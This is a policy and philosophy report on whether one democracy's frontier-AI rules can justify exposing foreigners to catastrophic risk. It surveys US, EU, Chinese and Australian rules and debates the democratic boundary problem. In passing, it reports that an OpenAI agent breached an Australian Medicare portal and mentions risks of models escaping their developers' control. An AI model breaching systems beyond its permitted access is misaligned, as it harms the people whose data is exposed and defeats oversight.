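# Democratically chosen national AI safety rules and the risks they impose on other countries

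## The question, the terms and how national AI rules differ

Governments treat the most capable artificial intelligence systems very differently. Some require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, others rely on companies' promises, and many have no rules for such systems. A model that a company builds under one country's rules may help someone release a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers in another country, where the people harmed had no vote on those rules. Can a fair democratic decision in one country justify exposing people abroad to that danger? Political philosophers approach the question through an old dispute over who should have a say in which decisions, and international lawyers through the rules on pollution and other harm that crosses borders.

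Milder versions of the problem already exist. *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes cancer-detection algorithms that misdiagnose patients in poorer countries because developers trained them on data from rich countries, which didn't cover those patients' skin tones and diseases. A health ministry that learns of this can at least stop buying the product. The problem is harder when nobody offered the model for sale in the exposed country, because the country then has nothing to refuse.

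### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. Legislators need a threshold that developers can check in advance, so they usually base it on computing power. California's Senate Bill 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Because this number only approximates capability and will become outdated, the statute requires a state department to review the definition every year from January 2027.

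In this report, a country is permissive relative to another if its rules allow AI development or release that the other country's rules would forbid or restrict. The other country is then strict relative to the first. The same country can therefore be strict relative to one country and permissive relative to another.

An act exposes people to risk when it subjects them to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm ever happens. Someone who sleeps through a gas leak that never ignites was still exposed. This matters here because the worst dangers of frontier AI would be rare and very large, and a complaint that had to wait for the harm would come too late to help anyone. SB 53 also deals with exposure. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property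 damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition has no territorial limit, so on its face deaths in Jakarta count the same as deaths in Fresno.

A spillover, which economists call an externality, is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people outside the group that made it. If an AI project in one country produces a cheap new antibiotic, neighbouring countries gain from a decision they had no part in, and a fair account of the project's effects on them has to include that gain.

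Democratic legitimacy is the standing a decision gains from a fair process in which the people it governs have an equal say. A legitimate decision can still be unwise, but the losing side has a reason to go along with it, because they had a vote, the count was fair, and they may win next time. That reason applies to citizens of the permissive country who opposed its AI rules but not, at least in the same form, to citizens of the country next door, who had no vote. Much of the dispute is over whether those neighbors have some other reason to accept the rules.

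### Choosing, exposing and responding

People often treat three questions as one: whether a country may choose its own AI rules, whether that choice permits it to expose outsiders to risk, and what the outsiders may do about it.

Few people would deny that a country can have every right to set its own AI rules and still use that right to wrong somebody. If people abroad complain that the rules expose them to risk, a minister who replies "our parliament voted for this" has defended the country's authority to make the rules but has not addressed whether it is right to impose that risk on them.

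The opposite mistake is just as common. Even if a critic proves that the permissive country wrongs its neighbours, it does not follow that they may impose tariffs, let alone sabotage a data centre. The response might do more damage than the risk, or harm people who had no part in the decision. Some responses also need no wrong to justify them. A strict country can bar a foreign model from its own market without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, because it is choosing its own rules, as the permissive country says it did.

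### What the rules require

The US federal government relies mainly on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers vaguely to future laws. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. The text had no dates. The companies and the government agreed some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), but the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. One pledge is weaker still, because each company only "will aim to" have an independent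 board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post).

The binding American rules come from the states. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, identifies California's SB 53 as the first. The law requires large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The state therefore enforces a level of safety that each company chooses for itself. It does not license frontier models or forbid the release of any. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

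New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern. The final version, signed in March 2026, brought several definitions into line with California's and gave a new state office the power to write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). On 17 November, the attorney general announced a new unit to enforce the Act, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster,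 identifies it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

A foreign government would learn little from this reporting. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and so does New York, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out. Californian officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the statute doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. Outsiders can count on the published frameworks, the transparency reports that accompany new models and, from 2027, an anonymized annual summary of incidents.

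The European Union has the strongest powers of any jurisdiction in the table below. Its AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, and Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that it also covers providers outside the Union whose systems affect people inside it. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, its maker must also test it, mitigate the risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission can order a model's withdrawal only from the European market, and the Act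 directs providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", so people in countries such as Kenya or Peru get comparable protection only by accident.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 2023, are similarly limited in scope. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and do not cover organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public. They mainly address what the services produce, including its effect on public opinion.

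Australia, by contrast, is mostly affected by frontier AI developed elsewhere. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal, the government announced plans for a dedicated regulator that could punish companies that neglect security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials have also suggested making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by one's own model. None of this was law at the time of the announcement.

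| Rule | Standing in December 2026 | Main requirements | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: White House accord | Voluntary | By 31 December: form a safety team, hire an external auditor, announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027: have minimum internal standards in place | Stan |
| California: SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report; report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | AGORA |
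| New York: RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Bot Mutiny |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo a yearly independent audit, from 2028 | Morrison Foerster |
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 under the Act's timetable | All: documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary. Systemic-risk models: testing, mitigation, incident reports, security | The Act, articles 53, 55 and 101 |
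| China: Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | For public services able to influence opinion: pass a security assessment and file the algorithm with the authorities | The Measures, article 17 |
| Australia | No dedicated law; plans of 10 November 2026 | None yet | Information Age |

Rules elsewhere are looser. Singapore uses voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules, India has non-binding guidelines, and Brazil's bill was still pending in the lower house when Oweke wrote. The Council of Europe has an AI treaty that would bind the states that ratify it, but Golpayegani and colleagues report that none had done so as of March 2026.

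No rule in the table sets a maximum chance of disaster, so the statutes don't show how much danger California or the European Union has agreed to accept on anyone's behalf. The rules differ in what developers must disclose, who checks them and the penalties for a breach. Using hypothetical risk levels helps show what is at stake morally.

### Two countries and one project

In a hypothetical case, two countries have 50 million people each. One permits an AI project that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 500,000 people in each country, which is 5 expected deaths a year in each. The project also saves 8 lives a year at home, say through better medicine. The permissive country gains 3 lives a year on balance, so its voters approve the project in a fair vote. The neighbour, where the project saves no one, loses 5 a year. With everything else fixed, the neighbour's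 net result depends on how many lives the project saves there.

| Lives saved abroad each year | Permissive country | Neighbour | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | −5 | −2 |
| 4 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| 6 | +3 | +1 | +4 |

If the project saves no lives abroad, it kills more people than it saves, and the vote passes only because half of the deaths are among people who are not voting. The moral question is whether a country may favour its own citizens when doing so causes a larger loss to others. To defend the project by weighing lives, a government would have to count one life at home as worth more than one and two-thirds next door, since a gain of 3 has to outweigh a loss of 5. Or it could refuse to weigh them and argue that the decision is its own to make. Compensation would not solve the problem, because fully compensating the neighbour would take benefits worth 5 lives and the permissive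 country has gained only 3.

Once the project saves 4 lives abroad, the total becomes positive and anyone who counts all lives equally should favour it. The neighbour is still worse off, so the question becomes whether a larger gain to some people may justify a smaller loss to others who never agreed to bear it. Compensation could work here. If the permissive country redirected enough of the benefit to save one more person abroad and one fewer at home, it would still be 2 lives ahead and the neighbour would have lost nothing. Economists call this the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a policy passes when the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The test does not require the winners to actually pay, so a neighbour who receives nothing may reasonably question its value.

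If the medicine saves 6 lives abroad, both countries gain. The neighbour can no longer object that it loses lives on balance, but it can still object that it was not asked. Its parliament might have rejected the project because it was unwilling to risk a hundredth of its population for anything, or because the people the medicine saves are not the people who would die in the disaster. A healthy citizen who doesn't need the medicine still bears the risk. The remaining question is whether benefiting people on average gives a government the authority to risk their lives.

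The averages also don't show that all the expected deaths come from one rare disaster. Each year the project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, and otherwise it kills nobody. Over fifty years the chance of disaster is about 1 in 2,000, so the neighbour's citizens will very probably live out their lives exposed to the risk but unharmed. For any one of them the yearly chance of dying this way is 1 in 10 million. Some people will think that too small to complain about, while others will object because the possible disaster is so large.

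The example is more favorable to the permissive country than reality is, in two ways. It assumes that everyone knows the odds, but nobody can estimate them confidently for a real frontier project. It also assumes that voters bear half of the danger they approve. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if a danger fell evenly on everyone, an American majority that counted only American deaths would leave out about 96 percent of the deaths.

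### The five positions

Defenders of national choice hold that each democracy may set its own level of AI risk, and that countries must tolerate some of the consequences of one another's choices. Others also appeal to democracy but argue that everyone exposed to the risk must have a say, so a vote in one country cannot settle the matter. Those who argue from individual rights hold that a majority cannot waive another person's right to safety. The position from international law rests on states' existing duty to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not cause significant harm in other states. Advocates of a common minimum want countries to agree on a minimum level of safety and leave each free to choose its own rules above it.

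## The case for letting each democracy set its own level of AI risk

Suppose that voters in the hypothetical case's permissive country know the exact odds of a disaster. One has a daughter with a disease that the project might cure, and would accept twice the risk. Another thinks that 8 lives a year cannot justify any chance of losing 500,000 at once. Neither has miscalculated; they disagree about how much a society should give up to avoid the disaster. A risk assessor can tell them how likely it is but cannot settle that question, and reasonable people will still disagree about it however good the estimates become.

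Defenders of national choice argue that when people disagree about how much AI risk to accept, a fair vote should decide. A project either goes ahead or it doesn't, so somebody's judgement about the risk will prevail, and a fair vote counts everyone's judgement equally. A foreign government or international panel that overruled the result would be replacing the voters' attitude to risk with its own, rather than correcting an error. It would have to explain why cautious people deserve more authority than bold ones.

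Letting each democracy set its own level of AI risk also protects strict countries. One electorate can ban a dangerous project that another accepts, and a government that wants other countries to respect its ban has some reason to respect their decisions to allow such projects.

### Why a people needs a boundary

A democracy cannot decide by vote who its first voters are, because it would already have to know who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In *Democracy's Domain* (2009), the political philosopher David Miller argues that the answer depends partly on what a group must be like to govern itself well. In the more demanding conception of democracy he discusses, citizens try to reach decisions by argument rather than just counting preferences. This requires some sympathy for one another, some shared ethical principles and enough trust to believe that opponents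 will keep their word. The membership also has to be stable, so that people who give way on one question can expect others to give way on the next.

For AI, these conditions favour a national parliament over an electorate convened only for this subject. A parliament that permits a risky project can spend some of the proceeds on the people it endangers, tighten the rules after an accident and answer for both at the next election. Its voters also bear the consequences of caution, such as delayed medicines or lower wages. A worldwide electorate on AI risk would have no common budget, and people who expected none of the benefits could vote for maximum caution without giving anything up.

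Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion from the value of belonging to a nation. Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, start from what they call encompassing groups, which people can belong to without achieving anything and whose common culture shapes their members' tastes, careers and sense of who they are. Members live better when the group prospers and outsiders respect it, and they are usually the best judges of what it needs. Margalit and Raz conclude that a group that forms a substantial majority in a territory may decide whether the territory becomes a state. They stress that this right only settles who makes the decision, so the group's choice binds even if it is wrong.

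Their article is about statehood, but they derive the right from a broader value, a group's political control over its own affairs, and a defender of national AI rules can appeal to that value directly. If a parliament's decisions counted only when they were correct, whoever judged their correctness would be the real ruler. On this view, a parliament that underestimates the danger of a new model has decided badly but still had the right to decide.

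### Costs that cross borders in both directions

Defenders of national control argue that AI rules can be a country's own affair even though the danger crosses borders, because almost every national policy affects other countries. When the US central bank raises interest rates, governments that borrowed in dollars struggle to repay. A country that trains too few doctors recruits them from poorer countries, and one whose farms overuse antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that spread abroad. Defenders conclude that if a government needed the consent of everyone its decisions affected, it could decide almost nothing on its own.

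This refutes the case for banning all spillovers, but hardly anyone proposes such a ban. A critic can object only to spillovers that cause a certain size or kind of harm. Of these examples, resistant bacteria are the most like dangerous AI because they kill people, and they also give foreigners the strongest grounds for complaint.

A stronger reply is that strict rules also affect other countries. If the United States delayed by a year a medicine that would have saved lives evenly across the world, almost all of those who died waiting would be foreigners. The neighbour in the hypothetical case would also harm another country if it had a veto. In the version where the project saves 4 lives abroad, the neighbour would save a net 1 life a year by blocking it, and the permissive country would lose 3.

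The medical benefits are real. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 about a molecular machine whose discovery the company had announced and which might offer a new way to edit genes, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also warned that people could use AI to develop biological weapons, so his speech supports both sides.

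Cyber defence works similarly, because hospitals in many countries run the same software. A rule that keeps a powerful model from security teams in one country leaves flaws unpatched in all of them. *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks, an expert on US–China technology relations, as saying that "cyber vulnerabilities don’t map neatly onto state borders". But attackers can use the same model to find those flaws, so whether a delay hurts or protects people abroad depends on who would have had the model first and how quickly defenders could have patched them.

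Critics may reply that failing to help people is less serious than endangering them, so a country that bans a project wrongs nobody by not inventing a medicine. That is plausible for medicines that do not exist yet, but less so when a government cuts off something that people abroad already use. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how US government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Users in Nairobi or Seoul had no more say in that shutdown than they have in US decisions to let dangerous models be built. Anyone who thinks outsiders must have a say in permissive rules needs to explain why they should have none in a shutdown.

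### When nobody agrees on the odds

Defenders also point out that experts disagree about how large the risk is. They conclude that nobody abroad is entitled to treat the danger as established and that each country should act on its own best estimate.

Suppose again that the hypothetical project saves 8 lives a year at home and 4 abroad, and that a disaster would kill 500,000 people in each country. The permissive country gains if the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 62,500, but the neighbour gains only if it is below 1 in 125,000.

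| Yearly chance of disaster | Permissive country, net lives | Neighbour, net lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | +7.5 | +3.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | +3 | −1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −42 | −46 |

So if both countries care only about lives saved and lost at home, their interests conflict only when the true odds lie between 1 in 125,000 and 1 in 62,500. At lower odds both should want the project, and at higher odds neither should. Real estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of two, so much of the disagreement between permissive and strict countries may be about how large the risk is rather than whose lives count.

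This helps the defender less than it seems to. A vote is a fair way to choose between attitudes to risk, but it is not evidence about how likely a disaster is. If the permissive country's voters are wrong about the odds, people abroad may die because of a mistake they had no chance to correct. The defender can reply that foreign officials might be wrong too, but that is a reason to pool evidence, and it doesn't justify letting the most optimistic country's estimate decide for everyone.

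### Whether a world body would be more democratic

Critics who want to protect people in other countries have to say who should provide that protection. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu has the same vote as India, which has more than 100,000 times as many people, and many delegates represent governments that nobody freely elected. In the Security Council, any of five countries can veto a decision. Voters in a democracy can dismiss the government that sets their AI rules, but no electorate could dismiss the officials responsible if either UN body set them.

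Margalit and Raz consider a version of this problem when they ask why an impartial international tribunal shouldn't judge a group's claim to independence. They concede that this would be "a far superior solution", and reject it only because the world has no reliable way to enforce such judgments. Writing in 1990, they saw no prospect of one in the near future. They therefore defend letting a nation judge its own case as the best arrangement available, and their argument would weaken if a trustworthy tribunal existed. Variety among countries also lets governments copy rules that work and avoid those that fail, provided that one country's failure doesn't ruin the others too.

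### Thierer's case against a global regulator

The policy analyst Adam Thierer made many of these practical arguments early in the debate over frontier AI. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Thierer (2023) calls proposals for a global regulatory authority "both unwise and unlikely to work".

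Thierer thinks a global regulator would not work, because he expects most governments to refuse a ban or a pause while their adversaries keep building. He wants the United States to match any capability its adversaries acquire. He also thinks a global regulator would be unwise, because regulation can block new technologies. Under the precautionary principle, as he describes it, developers may not release a technology until a regulator has approved it. He prefers "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to build, with restrictions only on particular uses that have proved dangerous enough to need them.

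Thierer argues that precaution has hidden costs "of saying no": products that never appear, higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs. It also stops people from learning by trial and error. Thierer cites accounts of American regulation cutting that learning short in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. A global regulator might create new existential dangers by blocking technologies that would have reduced old ones, or by provoking hostility between countries. Thierer also warns against "threat inflation", alarm beyond what a disinterested analysis would justify.

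Nuclear power is an awkward example for a defender of national choice, because fallout from the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl reached Sweden and Britain. Learning by trial and error also works best when the errors are survivable and the people running the trial bear the consequences. Thierer partly allows for this. He accepts that some uses of AI, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, may need precaution. He also wants governments, companies and professional bodies to coordinate constantly through informal standards, but he opposes a central authority with the power to forbid.

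Thierer later used the argument against regulators inside the United States. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" during which Congress would block new AI-specific rules, including those of the states, and in 2025 he argued for it before a House subcommittee. He therefore may not support a case based on self-government, since California's voters are also a political community, and many of the dangers their legislature regulates come from outside the state. Thierer could answer that AI is interstate commerce, which the constitution gives Congress authority to regulate. But he consistently wants fewer restrictions on developers, and he favours whichever level of government will impose fewer.

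### The United States at the United Nations

The US government officially supports national control of AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Washington argued that the UN was the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance the next day. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes the Dialogue as a yearly meeting for discussion, which gives it much less authority than the centralized control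 Kratsios rejected.

American officials have repeated the position since. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios defended it by arguing that bureaucracy and central control would keep the spread of AI from improving people's lives, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg criticised the idea, which he attributed to the UN, that every country should own its own computers, data and models (*The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, 2026). Two days later he offered other countries "innovation sovereignty" instead, which IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes as partnership among free-market economies. Helberg measures a country's sovereignty by its ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. A country could be highly sovereign in that sense without having any influence over the risks its partners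 create.

President Trump took the same position at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. It also mentions a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, so Washington accepts some cooperation while refusing to give an international body authority over American AI.

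Few other governments took that view as far. Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026) reports that on 21 September twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for such a body, and that the United States stayed out. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China, the other leading developer, is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China might still reject a treaty that required inspections, but its position weakens the argument that global rules are futile because rivals will never agree. A government cannot fairly justify refusing global rules by predicting that everyone will refuse them when its own refusal is a large part of the reason for that prediction.

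The American statements also rely less on democracy than the philosophers do. Kratsios and Helberg talk mostly about growth and bureaucracy, and any state, elected or not, can claim the right to control its own AI policy. Russia's deputy ambassador, for instance, told the Security Council that each state should decide on controls at the national level, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The Russian and American claims are alike if they rest on sovereignty, but the American claim is stronger if it rests on a fair vote among equals. In that case, it matters whether American voters actually chose these rules, and whether a vote can give a country the right to set its own level of AI risk.

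### From a country's own citizens to people abroad

The argument from self-government supports a parliament's authority over its own citizens and companies, including those who voted against the project. It is also a reason for foreigners not to dictate the result, but it is not a reason for them to accept the danger.

The philosophers Margalit and Raz describe self-government as control over matters "concerning the group and its members". Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that anyone drawing a democracy's boundaries must consider together where and to whom its decisions apply, who takes part in them, and which issues it may decide. If a decision's effects spread abroad while the people who take part in it stay the same, the justification for self-government covers fewer people than the decision affects. A defender can reply that AI rules apply only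 to companies at home and that foreigners merely feel the consequences. That may explain why foreigners have no vote, but they can still object to those consequences, just as people can object to smoke from a factory whose house rules don't apply to them.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that people abroad have sufficient reason to accept some risk they did not choose. Defenders can offer three good candidates for that reason.

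The most natural argument appeals to mutual exposure. Each country endangers the others with its power stations, aircraft and laboratories, and each gains from the freedom to do so, so perhaps they should tolerate the risks of one another's AI as well. This argument requires the dangers to be roughly equal in both directions and each country to have a real opportunity to impose them. Frontier AI doesn't meet these conditions today, because a few countries build the most capable models and most build none. Australia's government had to deal with an American company's agent inside its Medicare portal, but no Australian company has a comparable agent that could expose Americans to similar risks. Defenders could widen the comparison to all the risks that countries impose on one another, but they would then have to show that those risks are roughly equal overall.

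Others argue that foreigners seem to have little to complain about if they gain more from AI than they risk. This argument requires that the benefits reach the same people who bear the danger, at a price they can pay, and that a safer project could not have delivered them. Helberg's offer shows the difficulty, since a partnership among free-market economies directs the benefits to partners, while an engineered virus would also infect people elsewhere. Even a generous benefit may not create an obligation if nobody asked for it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He argued that someone who has enjoyed the broadcasts does not thereby owe the others a day of broadcasting. Unrequested medicine seems even less likely to oblige someone to accept a chance of dying in an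 AI disaster.

Small risks add up, so a low probability of harm is not enough on its own to justify imposing a risk on other countries. In the hypothetical case, each person's yearly chance of dying is 1 in 10 million, and people impose larger risks on strangers by driving to work. But if a hundred such projects run at once and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 1 in 20 over fifty years. Twenty countries could reach that total by approving five projects each, and each could truthfully call its own share tiny. An argument from low probability would therefore need a limit on the combined risk, a way to divide it among countries, and estimates good enough to check whether any country has exceeded its share. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report, told the Security Council in 2025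 that governments must plan for losses of control over AI "even if their probability is small", according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine transcript of the meeting. A government can plan for a danger and still permit it, but if it calls the danger negligible, it has to support that estimate with evidence.

Defenders who can establish none of these premises may fall back on the claim that someone has to decide and that nobody has a better right to do so than a national parliament. Margalit and Raz make the most careful version of this claim, because they attach conditions to it. They say a new state must prevent or minimise grave damage to other countries' legitimate interests, for example through free-trade agreements, access to ports or demilitarised zones. They do not require neighbours to consent, and they accept that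 a group may pursue its vital interests even when this considerably disadvantages others. An AI equivalent might be prompt incident reports to foreign governments, or access for their inspectors to the laboratories where companies test dangerous models. On those terms a democracy could choose a higher level of risk than its neighbours would like, but it would have to keep them informed of the consequences.

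## The case that everyone exposed to the risk must have a say

Even when a government keeps its neighbours informed, it is still deciding for them. Suppose the project in the hypothetical case saves no one abroad, and everyone who may vote does. In the permissive country 60 percent are in favour, so the project passes. In the neighbouring country 70 percent would have voted against it. If the two countries voted together, only 45 percent would be in favour and the project would fail. Nobody has changed their mind and both counts are honest, so the result depends entirely on who may vote.

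People who think that everyone exposed to the risk must have a say agree with defenders of national choice that reasonable people disagree about risk and that a fair vote should settle the disagreement. They differ only over who should vote. When half of the expected deaths are in another country, they want the votes of people in both countries counted together.

### Why a vote cannot choose the voters

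A preliminary vote on whether the neighbours should take part would raise the boundary problem again, because somebody would have to choose the voters for that vote too. The same is true of any earlier vote, so Miller concludes that a bounded democracy "cannot be democratic all the way down".

Some theorists infer that democratic principles don't determine who belongs in the electorate, and that one electorate is as good as another. Most reject this, because a state could then exclude anyone it liked and still count as a democracy. Rhodesia, where a white minority ruled, would count as one. If that is unacceptable, there must be some principle for choosing the voters that doesn't itself come from a vote.

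### From the people a decision affects to the people it might affect

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin looks for a principle for deciding who should have a vote. He asks why a national electorate seems natural, and answers that people who share a territory or a history usually affect one another's lives. He argues that these connected interests justify a common vote, and that territory is only a rough guide to them. A national fishing quota, for example, binds only the country's own fishermen but affects foreign ones too.

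Goodin therefore favours the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all", and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could support giving people a vote in other countries' elections. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

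Taken literally, the principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide. If they permit the AI project, they expose people in Jakarta to its risks, so those people should have had a vote. But if people in Jakarta do vote and help defeat the project, they are not exposed, and they may have had no right to vote on it. Counting exposure itself as an effect answers the objection that nobody abroad is affected until a disaster happens, but the principle is still circular because exposure also depends on the vote.

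Goodin's solution is to give a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome of the vote would leave better or worse off than they are now. In a vote on whether to permit a frontier AI project, permission might lead to an engineered virus that could spread to anyone on Earth, so everyone already has a claim to vote. People abroad also have an interest in which options Parliament puts on the ballot, since it could add a third, such as permission with foreign inspectors present. Almost anything could go on an agenda, so almost everyone has an interest in what does. Goodin concludes that the principle, applied consistently, would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

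Goodin accepts that a world vote on everything is impossible. It also seems absurd for school buildings and parking rules, where the case for including foreigners depends on what else a parliament might have discussed. The case for including them in decisions about AI doesn't depend on this, because an engineered virus could reach Kenya as a result of the AI rules themselves. Someone could therefore hold that exposed people should have a say over frontier AI and still reject a world vote on everything else.

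The principle also gives a say to people who stand to gain, however, so it does not favour caution. If a third country of 50 million that hopes to buy the project's medicine joins the vote, and 80 percent of its people are in favour, the joint vote becomes 57 percent in favour and the project passes again. Defenders of national choice asked why foreigners should have a say in permissive rules but not in shutdowns. By the same reasoning, a consistent supporter of the principle would reply that users abroad should have had a say in the June 2026 shutdown too.

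Goodin later argued, in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), that neighbours should vote together because their dealings with one another are usually frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain, and that distant people should join them when their dealings are too. An AI disaster would affect people deeply, but it would be rare and uncertain. By these criteria, daily trade with a country gives a clearer claim to a vote than a remote chance of dying from its mistakes. Goodin does allow that one unlikely encounter, such as meeting an oncologist, can matter more than many routine ones, so the criteria weaken the exposed person's claim but do not defeat it.

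### People whom the law binds

Many theorists avoid a worldwide electorate by adopting the all-subjected principle, under which a state owes a vote only to the people its decisions bind or coerce, not to everyone they affect. Miller prefers this principle for choosing voters, though he doesn't think it solves the whole boundary problem. Laws backed by force shape a person's life by opening some options and closing others, and a vote gives that person some protection against domination by lawmakers.

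A permissive AI law places some requirements on developers at home and otherwise leaves them free. It places none on a nurse in Nairobi, who cannot break it or be tried under it. Supporters of the all-subjected principle therefore conclude that the permissive country owes her no vote. It may still owe her protection from harm, but her complaint would then be about the danger, not about her exclusion from an election.

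The principle has an odd result when countries regulate beyond their borders. The EU's AI Act binds developers elsewhere whose systems affect people in the Union, so a Californian developer might claim a vote on the stricter European rules, while the nurse could claim none on the more permissive Californian ones. Goodin and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius make this kind of objection in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022). If Sweden made it a crime to run a betting website anywhere in the world, everyone in the world would be subject to Swedish law. Some real statutes are as broad, including an American one that forbids anyone anywhere from giving material support to terrorists.

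Miller replies that such laws don't shape the lives of people who will never break them, and that states should pass fewer of them instead of giving everyone in the world a vote. This is convincing for most foreigners and terrorism law, but less so for a foreign AI developer that must rewrite its testing plans to comply with EU rules.

A more basic objection is that people can lose control of their lives without being coerced. The political theorist Mark Warren, in another chapter of Fung and Gray's collection, argues that the all-subjected principle is neat "at the expense of relevance", because it excludes problems that arise when people in different countries depend on one another. A foreign virus, for example, would restrict the nurse more than a foreign tax form does. Goodin and Arrhenius suggest that being bound by a law is one way of being affected by it. If so, supporters of the all-subjected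 principle would have to show that no other effect, including a chance of death, is serious enough to justify a vote.

### Whether imposing a danger is coercion

If exposing people to danger were a form of coercion, the nurse would have a claim to a say even under the all-subjected principle. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh made the best-known argument for extending that principle to foreigners, though he applied it to migration.

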